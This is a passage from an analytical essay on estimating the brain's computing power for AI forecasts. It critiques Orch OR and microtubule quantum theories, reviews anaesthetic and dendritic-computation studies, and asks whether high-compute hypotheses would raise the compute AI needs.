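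Hagan and colleagues also compare microtubules to lasers, which stay coherent at room temperature because a power supply feeds in energy faster than it leaks away. In a neuron, the fuel molecule GTP might supply that energy. *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* (2024) makes the same objection, that Tegmark ignored the body's constant supply of energy. But pumping a laser keeps many light waves in step, and the resulting beam behaves much like a classical wave. Quantum computation requires preserving arbitrary superpositions of many qubits, which is much harder and takes elaborate error correction. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the spiral paths around a microtubule might provide error correction, but they don't explain how it would detect an error.

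Their last complaint is that in Tegmark's formula the coherence time rises with the square root of the temperature, so cooling a system would destroy its superpositions faster, the opposite of what experimenters see. They are right, although their own version contains the same factor. That factor comes from a cautious assumption Tegmark made. An ion disturbs a superposition more if the ion's position is more spread out. Tegmark used the smallest spread that the uncertainty principle allows, about a hundredth of a nanometre at body temperature, and this minimum shrinks as the ion gets hotter. Real ions in warm fluid are spread much more widely. So the formula can't be used to predict how coherence varies with temperature, but at body temperature the error makes Tegmark's coherence time too long.

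Tegmark therefore refuted a model that Orch OR's supporters didn't hold. But in their reply, the supporters reach neural timescales only by choosing, at nearly every step, the assumption that gives the longest decoherence time. Either a 0.2-nanometre shift or a billion tubulins alone would reduce the corrected figure to nanoseconds, which is too short for both versions of the theory.

### Objections from biology and energy

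Adams and Petruccione think decoherence has become one of the weaker objections. Since Tegmark wrote, researchers have reported that quantum effects may help plants and bacteria move energy efficiently during photosynthesis. This is a fair reply to the general claim that living things are too warm and wet for such effects. But the coherence reported in photosynthesis lasts around a picosecond or less, ten orders of magnitude short of 25 milliseconds.

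One argument against Orch OR, the theory that microtubules in neurons perform quantum computation, concerns the structure of microtubules. Their tubulins can pack into the tube wall in two patterns, the A lattice and the B lattice. Orch OR's qubits run along spiral paths that fit the A lattice, but the B lattice predominates in mouse brain tissue. Supporters reply that quantum effects may occur only in the minority of microtubules with the right geometry. This is possible, but it would leave fewer tubulins available, and nobody has shown that these microtubules exist in the right parts of the neuron.

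According to Adams and Petruccione, Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues argued in 2009 that the switching in Orch OR required large changes in tubulin's structure, and that any process able to drive them would use a lot of energy. Splitting one molecule of GTP releases about 8 × 10^-20 joules. If each of the 10^27 switches a second in the classical microtubule estimate used up one GTP, the brain would need 80 megawatts, compared with the 20 watts it runs on.

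The later versions of Orch OR, whose qubits are dipoles in rings of atoms, don't need large shape changes. McKemmish and colleagues also objected that the outer electrons of such a ring are already spread over all of it, so they can't be in a superposition of two places on it. The newer model instead uses the electron clouds of two or more rings.

More efficient switches don't remove the energy problem for classical computation, because erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules on any hardware. The brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, and 10^27 would take about three megawatts. Computation that erases nothing, such as quantum computation before the collapse, can in principle avoid this minimum. But in Hameroff's classical models each tubulin takes whatever state its neighbours push it into, which normally erases its previous state. Heat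 could flip tubulins at random without using any of the 20 watts, but random flips compute nothing. The energy limit therefore counts heavily against the classical figure of 10^27, which Tegmark's argument doesn't address.

Reimers and his colleagues also questioned how microtubules could hold a collective quantum state. The physicist Herbert Fröhlich had proposed that if a cell pumps energy into vibrating molecules fast enough, the energy condenses into the slowest vibration and the molecules move together. *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* (2026) derives the threshold that the pumping must pass. Reimers and his colleagues argued that Orch OR needs a strong, coherent form of this condensation, and that a weak, classical form explains the megahertz vibrations found in microtubules. Hameroff and Penrose answered by citing the resonances that Bandyopadhyay's group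 found in single microtubules at kilohertz to gigahertz frequencies. These resonances don't answer the objection, because classical objects resonate too. *Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology* (2026) describes growing experimental support for Fröhlich's effect in several proteins, but this helps Orch OR only if the condensation is strong and coherent.

### Testing Penrose's collapse underground

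Physicists have also tested, without using brains, the idea that gravity collapses superpositions. In Lajos Diósi's version, collapse makes particles jiggle slightly, and charged particles that jiggle give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi, Catalina Curceanu, Diósi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, and reported in 2021 that they had found no sign of it. The theory fits their result only if it treats the mass of each nucleus as spread over at least 0.5 × 10^-10 metres. That is about ten times the value that follows from how nuclei sit in the crystal, so the experiment rules out the simplest form of the theory.

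Penrose's own proposal gives an average time to collapse but doesn't describe how particles move during it, so it makes no definite prediction about radiation. If the limit did apply to his proposal, it would be a serious problem for Orch OR. A nucleus spread over 0.5 × 10^-10 metres and shifted by only a nucleus's width has very little gravitational energy, so collapse within 25 milliseconds would take more than 10^23 tubulins, and the brain has about 10^20. A shift of 0.2 nanometres would reduce the number to about 4 × 10^14, but decoherence would then act tens of thousands of times faster. Wiest and Puniani, who defend Orch OR, say they could adopt another theory of collapse if experiments rule out Penrose's. These experiments test only collapse, and a brain could in principle perform quantum computation without it.

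### Light and energy in microtubules

Supporters now rely mostly on experiments. An experiment may show that a quantum effect occurs in something neurons contain, that the brain uses the effect, or that the brain computes with it. Only the last finding would change a compute estimate.

The best evidence for a quantum effect comes from tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs and emits ultraviolet light. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported superradiance in microtubules, meaning that many tryptophans acted together as a single, brighter emitter. They measured quantum yield, the ratio of light emitted to light absorbed, at room temperature. Ma and Wang (2026) report in their critical review, *Quantum theories of consciousness*, that tens of thousands of tryptophans took part and that assembled microtubules had a higher yield. Wiest and Puniani emphasise that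 the effect grows with the size of the structure, whereas most people expect quantum effects to fade with size.

The results from Babcock and colleagues are good evidence that a collective quantum effect can exist in warm protein. But the samples weren't living brains, and the effect depends on ultraviolet light. The team's suggestion that axons might carry such light between neurons is speculation.

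A 2023 experiment by Aarat Kalra and colleagues, who included Hameroff and Penrose, found that energy from absorbed light travels 6.6 nanometres between tryptophans in a microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) gives the distances with anaesthetics added as 5.6 nanometres for etomidate and 5.8 for isoflurane, reductions of 12–15%. Ma and Wang think it is difficult to explain the full distance by ordinary hopping from molecule to molecule, which would make this another quantum effect. But even the full distance is shorter than one tubulin, which is 8 nanometres long, while Orch OR needs superpositions that span thousands of neurons.

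The energy in these experiments can last about 10^-8 seconds, which Ma and Wang cite in support of coherence times of 10^-8 to 10^-6 seconds. But energy lifetime and coherence time are different quantities. A molecule can hold absorbed energy for 10^-8 seconds without being in a superposition for any of that time.

Bandyopadhyay's group has the most direct evidence that neurons use microtubule vibrations. In cultured neurons, it found megahertz and gigahertz oscillations in microtubules that matched firing, in the same neuron and in others, better than the membrane voltage did. It also reports that driving the microtubules at their resonant frequencies changed when neurons fired. Ma and Wang want other researchers to establish that the results are stable and reproducible. The results are hard to reconcile with experiments from the early 1960s in which squid axons still fired after researchers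 replaced their contents with artificial solutions. Wiest and Puniani reply that the interior may still matter in an intact cell. Even if Bandyopadhyay's group is right, the vibrations could be entirely classical.

### Anaesthetics

If consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, anaesthetics might work by disrupting those states, and drugs that stabilise microtubules might interfere with anaesthesia. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested the second prediction on eight male rats. Every few days the rats breathed 4% isoflurane until they could no longer turn over when placed on their backs. After three to six sessions each rat received epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules, and the sessions continued. The people timing the rats didn't know which injections contained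 the drug. Seven of the eight rats then took longer to reach that point. The average delay was 69 seconds (95% confidence interval 37 to 109, p = 0.0016).

The study's weakness is that every rat had its control sessions first, so growing tolerance to isoflurane would produce the same pattern. Khan and colleagues checked this in four rats that never received the test drug. Those rats also slowed by 69 seconds, though over about 70 days. The researchers estimated that tolerance could have added at most 40 seconds in the main experiment, which they considered too small to explain the result. But when they removed eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the delay became 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance could account for most or all of the delay. A group given dummy injections on the same schedule would have settled the question.

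A larger experiment in mice had mixed results. Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, gave twelve mice epothilone D, a close relative of the rat drug, every day for two weeks, and twelve others salt water. The treated mice became more sensitive to isoflurane. Half of them lost the ability to right themselves at a concentration of 0.75%, against 0.97% for the controls. Paclitaxel, which also stabilises microtubules, had a small effect in the other direction, 1.05% against 0.98%. Neither drug significantly changed how long the mice took to become anaesthetised. Wiest and Puniani call the study a dramatic confirmation that drugs acting on microtubules interact with isoflurane, and Ma and Wang say that it broadly replicated the rat results. The study supports some link between microtubules and anaesthesia, but not the prediction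 that stabilising microtubules delays anaesthesia, since one stabiliser made the mice easier to anaesthetise.

Such a link has ordinary explanations. Khan and colleagues accept that an anaesthetic could disturb the transport of cargo along microtubules, thereby weakening signalling at synapses. In *In vivo changes in zebrafish anesthetic sensitivity*, Dubey, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested zebrafish larvae without a motor protein that carries mitochondria. These larvae were more sensitive to propofol and etomidate, less sensitive to dexmedetomidine, and no different with ketamine. A transport fault can therefore change how an animal responds to anaesthetics without involving quantum states.

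Isoflurane also acts on proteins unrelated to microtubules. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) describes experiments on a protein that releases calcium inside cells. Changing a single amino acid stopped isoflurane from activating the protein, and mice with the altered protein resisted the anaesthetic. Wiest and Puniani accept that other targets contribute but think microtubules may be the main one. Their best argument is the long-known pattern that anaesthetics which dissolve better in oil are more potent. A simulation of eight anaesthetics binding to tubulin reproduced this pattern, which makes tubulin a plausible target, but many other proteins also have oily pockets where anaesthetics bind.

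### Nuclear spins and brain scans

The evidence on Fisher's proposal, in which phosphorus nuclei carry the quantum information, is separate, and Ma and Wang review it. Some calculations support the long coherence times the proposal needs, while others suggest that Posner molecules are less symmetrical than Fisher assumed and lose coherence much sooner. Nobody has observed entangled nuclei in a Posner molecule. Magnetic calcium nuclei should disturb the phosphorus spins, but in a 2020 experiment on mice, injections of a magnetic and a non-magnetic calcium isotope had the same effect on the depth of anaesthesia.

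Xenon is an anaesthetic, and a 2018 experiment in mice found that its isotopes with nuclear spin were less potent than those without it. The isotopes are almost identical chemically, so this suggests that a quantum property of the nucleus can influence the brain. One explanation involves pairs of electrons whose linked spins affect the outcome of a chemical reaction. In that case the quantum effect would change the amount of some chemical, and a simulation could represent it with an ordinary reaction rate.

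The boldest claim about whole brains comes from Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez, who in 2022 scanned awake people with an MRI sequence designed to suppress the usual signals. A small signal remained, in time with the heartbeat. They took it as a sign that hydrogen nuclei in brain water had become entangled, and argued that some unknown quantum process in the brain must have caused this. The signal weakened when people fell asleep and was related to short-term memory performance. A critic replied that ordinary magnetic interactions between distant molecules, together with the brain's pulsing at each heartbeat, could produce such a signal, and that small changes to the scanning sequence could create or remove it. Kerskens and López Pérez defended their controls. As of April 2026, Ma and Wang knew of no independent replication.

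None of these experiments tests whether the brain performs a quantum computation. Wiest and Puniani offer an indirect argument that it does, based on memory, but the argument relies on the limits of one standard classical model. With 100 neurons, that model can reliably store only about 15 patterns, and its capacity grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Quantum models can store far more, and people can recognise thousands of pictures in detail. In 2016, however, Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield described classical networks whose capacity grows much faster than the number of neurons.

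## How much could computation in dendrites raise the estimate?

Neuroscientists agree that dendrites process signals before passing them on, but disagree about how much computing power a machine would need to reproduce this. The dispute over microtubules is more basic, because critics doubt that they perform quantum computation at all. For dendrites, a forecaster can get anywhere from 10^13 to 10^24 FLOP/s for the whole brain, depending on which model of a single neuron she scales up.

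### What a point neuron leaves out

The simplest models treat a neuron as a single point with one voltage, so they don't represent where on the neuron a spike arrives. Between spikes, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level. Running such a model takes about 5 to 13 FLOP per simulated millisecond.

In a real neuron, a synapse's effect depends on its position, even if the dendrites only conduct current. Signals fade on the way to the cell body, so distant synapses have a weaker effect. Two excitatory inputs close together on a thin branch produce less than the sum of their separate effects, because less current flows through a synapse when the voltage around it is already high.

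Like axons, dendrites also contain channels that open in response to voltage, so they can produce spikes of their own. According to the review *Local processors*, these spikes can exceed the sum of the inputs that set them off, and depend on where and when those inputs arrive. Spikes from the cell body can also travel back into the dendrites. If one coincides with the right input there, the neuron may fire a burst.

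The NMDA receptor, a channel at many excitatory synapses, opens fully only if neurotransmitter has arrived and the surrounding membrane is already at a raised voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of its neighbours. In a standard model, the NMDA receptor's current takes about 70 milliseconds to fade, compared with 3 for the AMPA receptor's, so a branch can combine inputs that arrive tens of milliseconds apart.

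Much of this evidence comes from slices of tissue, but dendrites are also active in living animals. Carlsmith cites recordings by Jason Moore and colleagues (2017), who found that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often while the animals explored. Spikes use a lot of energy, which suggests that the dendritic spikes do something useful.

### Branches as small processing units

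Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tried to find a simple formula for what a neuron with active dendrites does. They simulated a hippocampal pyramidal cell, an example of the main type of neuron in the mammalian forebrain. Their compartmental model divided the cell into many small pieces and calculated the voltage in each. They activated dozens of synapses in varied arrangements across its dendrites and recorded how fast the cell fired.

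A two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in the cell's firing rate, while a single-layer network, which works like a point neuron, explained 82%. In the two-layer network, each of the cell's several dozen thin branches added up its inputs and passed the total through an S-shaped curve, and the cell body then added up the results and applied a threshold. Later experiments on rat neurons supported this model. Nearby inputs on one branch combined along an S-shaped curve, while inputs on different branches simply added up.

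*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon et al., 2020) reports a new kind of calcium spike, recorded in dendrites in slices of human cortex. Ordinary spikes are all or nothing, but these were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as the input grew. A branch that behaves this way can compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A point neuron can't do this, because if each input is enough to make it fire, both together will too.

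Researchers often cite this result as a sign of how powerful single neurons are, since an artificial network needs an extra layer to compute "exclusive or". That layer can consist of two units, though. A program could also model the branch with a curve that rises and then falls, which takes about as much computation as an S-shaped one.

### How much extra computation the branches need

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy when Carlsmith wrote his report and now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason why dendrites can't add very much. Carlsmith illustrates it with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. A point neuron takes 1,000 FLOP to add them up and, on a generous estimate, 10 more to apply its threshold, for a total of 1,010. Suppose instead that the inputs arrive on ten branches of 100 each, and that each branch applies its own curve, which takes 10 FLOP to compute. The branches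 then take 1,100 FLOP, and the cell body takes 10 to add up their outputs and 10 to apply the final threshold. The total is 1,120 FLOP, about 11% more than for the point neuron.

Each subunit therefore adds 11 FLOP. Dendrites form a branching tree, and a tree can't have more places to combine its inputs than it has inputs. Even 1,000 subunits would add only 11,000 FLOP, about eleven times the computation of the point neuron. The argument relies on each branch receiving input only from the synapses on it, and would fail if every subunit received every input, as units in many artificial networks do. Dendritic spikes complicate the argument because they travel in both directions, though the tree still limits which branches can influence each other. Several experts Carlsmith spoke to found the argument persuasive, and one was sceptical.

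One weakness of the argument, which Carlsmith points out, is that it compares the subunits with a point neuron that adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step, while the spike-based estimate counts only the spikes that arrive. At one spike a second per synapse, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to add. If a program has to recalculate 100 subunits every millisecond, even when no spikes arrive, it needs 1,100 FLOP per millisecond, over a thousand times as many.

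The increase is smaller than it sounds because the starting figure is so low. At 1,100 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, 10^11 neurons would need about 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the spike-based range. A thousand subunits per neuron would raise this to 10^18. A two-layer model like that of Poirazi and colleagues, with 50 subunits, would need about 5 × 10^16. The program might also avoid most of this computation. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested collecting the inputs over a longer period and then computing all the output spikes for that period together.

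These figures assume that each subunit is one simple curve. They would be much larger only if dendrites did something that simple curves can't reproduce with little computation.

### The seven-layer network

The best-known evidence for this comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They used a detailed compartmental model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of rat cortex, which Etay Hay and colleagues published in 2011. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the model's dendrites and recorded its voltage and output spikes. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the output from the input, millisecond by millisecond, and looked for one that was accurate.

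To test the method, they first used a point neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough to predict when it fired. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a millisecond in which the neuron fired than to one in which it didn't. The network's AUC was 0.997, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

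The layer 5 cell was much harder to model. Every fully connected network tested failed, including deep and wide ones. A temporal convolutional network, which slides a window along the recent past, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It reached an AUC of 0.9911 and explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage.

Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well on this version, with an AUC of 0.9913. The slow, voltage-dependent NMDA current therefore caused most of the difficulty, though even without it the cell was more complicated than a point neuron. They also simulated a single branch of a mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses, and four hidden units were enough to predict its effect on the cell body. One of the four responded most to inputs that arrived in sequence from the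 tip of the branch toward the cell body.

ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the Hebrew University brain centre where the three researchers worked, says that simulating one cortical neuron took 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons". The upper figure is close to seven layers times 128 channels. The count understates the computation, because each unit takes in thousands of numbers every millisecond.

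### From one neuron to 2 × 10^21

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the network needs and checked the result with Beniaguev. For each simulated millisecond, the first layer needs 1,278 inputs × 35 milliseconds of input history × 128 channels, or 5.7 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). The other six layers need 128 × 35 × 128 each, or 3.4 million in total. Together, the layers need about 10^7 multiply-adds per simulated millisecond, or 10^10 per second. Since each multiply-add is two FLOP, one neuron needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, which is two million times Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 and twice the 10^21 that he thought the brain was unlikely to need.

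He ranked this figure among estimates from several neuron models, each scaled up to the whole brain. The lowest estimate uses the ReLU, an operation in many artificial neurons that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Above it are a two-equation model that Eugene Izhikevich designed to reproduce the firing patterns of real neurons, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the flow of ions through a single compartment.

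| Model of each neuron | FLOP per step | Step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |
| Detailed compartmental model | 10^10 (very rough) | 1 ms | 10^24 |

The top figure is little better than a guess. An early version of the Beniaguev work reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the compartmental simulation, so Carlsmith multiplied the network's FLOP count by roughly 1,000. But running time depends on software and hardware as well as the number of FLOP. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a similar level of detail is 10^22, a hundredth of the top figure.

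The ladder ranks models by detail, but a more detailed model isn't necessarily a better guide to how much computation the brain needs. Carlsmith's best guess was that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model was more than enough, partly because simpler models had predicted neurons' behavior well. Many of the experts he interviewed agreed, while others were unsure or leaned towards higher figures. He thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions take.

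Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. About four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are granule cells, which are tiny and have about four short dendrites. Counting only the cortex's neurons, of which there are about 16 billion, divides the seven-layer figure by six, giving about 3 × 10^20.

### The same neuron with far fewer parameters

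The size of a fitted network, like Carlsmith's brain estimates, is only an upper bound, because a smaller network might do the same job. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that they had tried only fully connected and convolutional designs and that training doesn't always find the best solution a design allows. They released their data so that others could look for a smaller network.

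The convolutional design was wasteful for this job because it has no memory. At every millisecond, each layer has to read a 35-millisecond stretch of the layer below to account for earlier inputs. A neuron doesn't need to do this because its voltage and chemistry carry the effect of those inputs forward.

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) built that kind of memory into a model and fitted it to the same data. Their ELM neuron has about 20 memory units, each of which fades at its own learned rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates the memory based on its current state and the incoming signals. With 53,000 parameters, the ELM neuron passed the standard that Beniaguev and colleagues had set, an AUC of 0.991. The convolutional network had about 10 million parameters, and an LSTM, an older kind of network with memory,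 needed 266,000.

Spieler and colleagues then built a version called Branch-ELM that uses the layout of the dendrites. Each of its 45 virtual branches adds up neighbouring inputs, using a learned weight for each, and feeds the sum to the small network. Branch-ELM passed the threshold with 8,104 parameters, and a smaller version with 15 memory units reached 0.9915 with 5,329. This worked only because inputs that were next to each other in the data were usually neighbours on the dendrite. Accuracy fell when the researchers scrambled the order.

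The whole-brain figure can be recalculated with Carlsmith's method, allowing one multiply-add per parameter per millisecond.

| Network fitted to the layer 5 cell | Parameters | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, seven layers | 10 million | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 1 × 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Branch-ELM, 15 memory units | 5,329 | 1 × 10^18 |

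The figures in the last two rows are approximate. Letting the current at every synapse decay each millisecond would raise them by about 50%. But more than half of the parameters in these models are synaptic weights, and a program that used a weight only when a spike arrived would avoid most of the computation for those weights.

Three years of looking for a better design therefore cut the estimate by a factor of more than a thousand, without any change in what anyone knew about neurons. Most of the 2 × 10^21 from the 2020 result reflected the inefficiency of one network design, so a forecaster who took it as the brain's requirement would have overestimated that requirement. The new figure is about one order of magnitude above the top of the spike-based range and close to the 10^17 to 10^18 that comes from recalculating 100 to 1,000 simple subunits every millisecond. In Cotra's formula, where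 the speed of the brain counts almost twice, the drop from the first row to the last two lowers training compute by about five and a half orders of magnitude or a little more. At the growth rates given earlier, that moves a forecast by five to ten years.

Smaller models could exist, but probably not much smaller than the one in the last row unless the standard of accuracy is loosened. Spieler and colleagues also fitted a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 1,280 parameters to the data. It reached an AUC of only 0.912, so a plain point neuron doesn't capture this simulated cell's spikes to the millisecond. Removing the hidden layer from the ELM neuron also made it much worse.

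### Whether the simulated cell is the right target

All of these networks imitate a simulation, and researchers can't yet check the simulation properly against a living neuron because they would have to record or control the input at thousands of synapses at once. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, didn't think it obvious that compartmental models capture everything a neuron does. The simulation's input was also artificial. Random spikes may exercise the dendrites more than natural activity does, or they may miss effects that need a particular pattern of input. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) simulated a different pyramidal cell with input patterns modelled on those in living animals. They found that adding up the inputs and applying one curve to the total predicted the cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy.

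An AUC of 0.991 is also less demanding than it looks. If the neuron fires once a second, a network that wrongly predicts a spike in 1% of the 999 silent milliseconds produces about ten false spikes for every real one. If the brain depends on getting each spike right, a good enough model might have to be bigger than any in the table.

But the brain may not depend on the timing of individual spikes. Poirazi and colleagues explicitly applied their conclusion to neurons that communicate through their average firing rates, and in that case two layers did well. A neuron usually responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus. When Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike in a large simulated network, the whole pattern of firing was different within half a second. Both findings favour rates, because a brain that needed exact timing would have trouble coping with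 its own noise. Some circuits do use precise timing, such as the one that barn owls use to locate sounds. Carlsmith guessed that rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

Predicting every spike correctly may take more computation than doing the neuron's job. For example, the dendrites and cell body of a locust neuron that helps the animal dodge approaching objects appear to perform a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. A program could perform those in a few FLOP without simulating the cell.

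Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, training a real layer 5 neuron on a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith thought success would be very strong evidence for high estimates, but Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

The fitted networks also leave out most of the computation needed for learning. A full model of the brain would have to update its synapses as well as use them. Beniaguev and colleagues argue that only the first layer of their network should learn, because the other layers represent fixed properties of the cell. If so, learning would add to the computation for the synapses without multiplying the computation in the deeper layers.

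### Are human neurons more expensive?

The simulated cell came from a rat. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) describes the first recordings from the dendrites of human cortical neurons, which two teams, including that of Gidon et al., had just made. The recordings showed that human dendrites are electrically excitable, like those of rodents, but that the details may differ between species.

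Human and rodent dendrites differ most clearly in size. The 2026 review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of a pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 total about 11.6 millimetres on average in humans and 5.5 in rodents. In CA3, part of the hippocampus, the totals are 12.5 millimetres in humans and 7.5 in rats. A longer tree has room for more branches and synapses. Under the tree argument, doubling the number of subunits would double the computation. Doubling the width of every part of an ELM-style model would roughly quadruple the computation in its small network. Neither increase amounts to a full order of magnitude.

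Electrical differences could matter more, but the evidence conflicts. NMDA receptors made the rat cell hard to imitate, so a human neuron with stronger NMDA effects might need a bigger network to match it. However, the 2024 review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports a study in which human dendrites were much less able than mouse dendrites to produce NMDA spikes, probably because human dendrites are thicker. Gidon et al. found that calcium spikes were briefer in human dendrites than in rodent ones, while another team concluded that human and rodent neurons combine strong inputs in much the same way.

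*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review of detailed models of human cells, argues that the shape and electrical properties of human neurons in layers 2 and 3 raise their computational and memory capacity, and that this probably contributes to human intelligence. The review relies on simulations and on machine-learning methods applied to them, so the ELM result is a reason for caution. A measure of complexity based on the size of a fitted network could fall substantially when someone finds a better design.

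## If such a hypothesis were true, would AI need more compute?

Even if the brain performs 10^24 or 10^27 operations a second, a developer might match its abilities with a machine that performs 10^15, because the brain is only one example of how to do what it does. In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, learning that the old bridge contains a billion bricks instead of 100,000 removes the builder's reason for thinking that 100,000 are enough, but it doesn't give her a reason to think that she needs a billion.

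If the brain does its job on about 10^15 FLOP/s, as the spike-based estimate suggests, a computer with that speed and the right software could do it too. If a high-compute hypothesis were true, the brain would no longer be evidence that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, but the hypothesis would not establish a minimum either. Forecasters would need other evidence about how much compute the tasks need. Carlsmith points out that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that it is required.

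In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky makes a similar point about Cotra's whole forecast, which he treats as a "soft upper bound". By the time a developer can afford the expensive route Cotra describes, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who thought the brain's software was less than 1% as efficient as it could be. Karnofsky wouldn't bet on AI developers beating the brain's efficiency by much more than a hundredfold in the coming decades.

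If the brain usefully performed 10^27 operations a second, an AI that matched it at 10^15 FLOP/s would have to do the same work with a trillionth of the operations, which is hard to believe. A forecaster who accepts that all those operations are useful should therefore expect AI to need much more compute, but that assumption is the weak point of the argument.

### A chip modelled by its transistors

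Carlsmith applies the method to a computer to show how far a count of parts can overstate useful work. The V100, a graphics chip, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high, even though the transistor count and clock speed are right. Multiplying two numbers takes thousands of transistors working together, and many of the others store data, move it or sit idle.

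The microtubule figure of 10^27 is also a number of parts multiplied by a switching rate. Nobody knows what fraction of the switching would be useful in a neuron, and the chip's ratio doesn't help estimate it.

Better measurements might not settle the matter either. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but didn't explain how the chip processes information. Researchers who could record every tubulin in a neuron might still be unable to explain how the neuron processes information.

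### Four conditions

A high-compute hypothesis raises the compute requirement in a forecast only if all of these hold:

1. The hypothesis is true of the brain.
2. Cognition uses the extra computation.
3. No cheaper method does the same job.
4. The tasks in the forecast need that job done.

Orch OR needs quantum states that probably don't survive in a neuron. Even if it were true, it might not affect a compute forecast, since it is a theory of consciousness. Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs and outputs, not by conscious experience, so an AI that wrote a good peer review without experiencing anything would still have done the task. Orch OR would affect the forecast only if Penrose were also right that some abilities, such as mathematical understanding, depend on the conscious process.

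Dendritic computation is real, and neurons very probably use it. It fails as a reason to think AI needs more compute, mostly because another method needs less. Researchers showed this by fitting the same simulated neuron with a network more than a thousand times smaller.

Some tasks, however, have no known method that takes little compute. Carlsmith's example is RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that took some 900 years of processor time to split into its two prime factors. He estimates that a neuron receives between 10,000 and 100,000 bits a second, more than enough to state such a problem, so its limited input and output don't prove that the computation in between is simple. Neurons don't appear to be factoring numbers, but nobody has a general argument that rules out every hard problem of this kind.

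Whether AI would need to do the work that the hypothesized mechanism does depends on how broad the forecast is. Paul Christiano expects that on at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources, so its computation would be close to the minimum those tasks require. A forecast of when AI will do everything a person can do has to include those tasks, but a forecast of when AI will speed up scientific research may not.

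All four conditions have to hold, so a forecaster multiplies her credences in them, each conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose she gives 10% to large-scale processing in microtubules, 20% to cognition using it, 30% to there being no method that needs less compute, and 50% to the tasks needing this processing. The product is 0.3%. If she thinks evolution would never have kept so much unused processing capacity, she might raise the 20% to 80%, which makes the product 1.2%. Putting her 10% for the biology straight into the forecast would overstate the probability that the hypothesis raises compute needs many times over.

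Forecasters also have to allow for how hard it is to find a more efficient method. Carlsmith distinguishes the FLOP/s needed to perform a task by any means from the FLOP/s needed by a system that real training and engineering could produce. A very efficient program might exist that no developer would find, and Cotra's method is about training, so it depends on what developers can find. This difficulty is probably the strongest reason a high-compute brain could mean that AI needs more compute. If hundreds of millions of years of evolution produced only a compute-heavy method, efficient ones may be rare. But evolution could build only with cells, so it may never have been able to use methods that need little compute on a chip.

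### The Landauer limit

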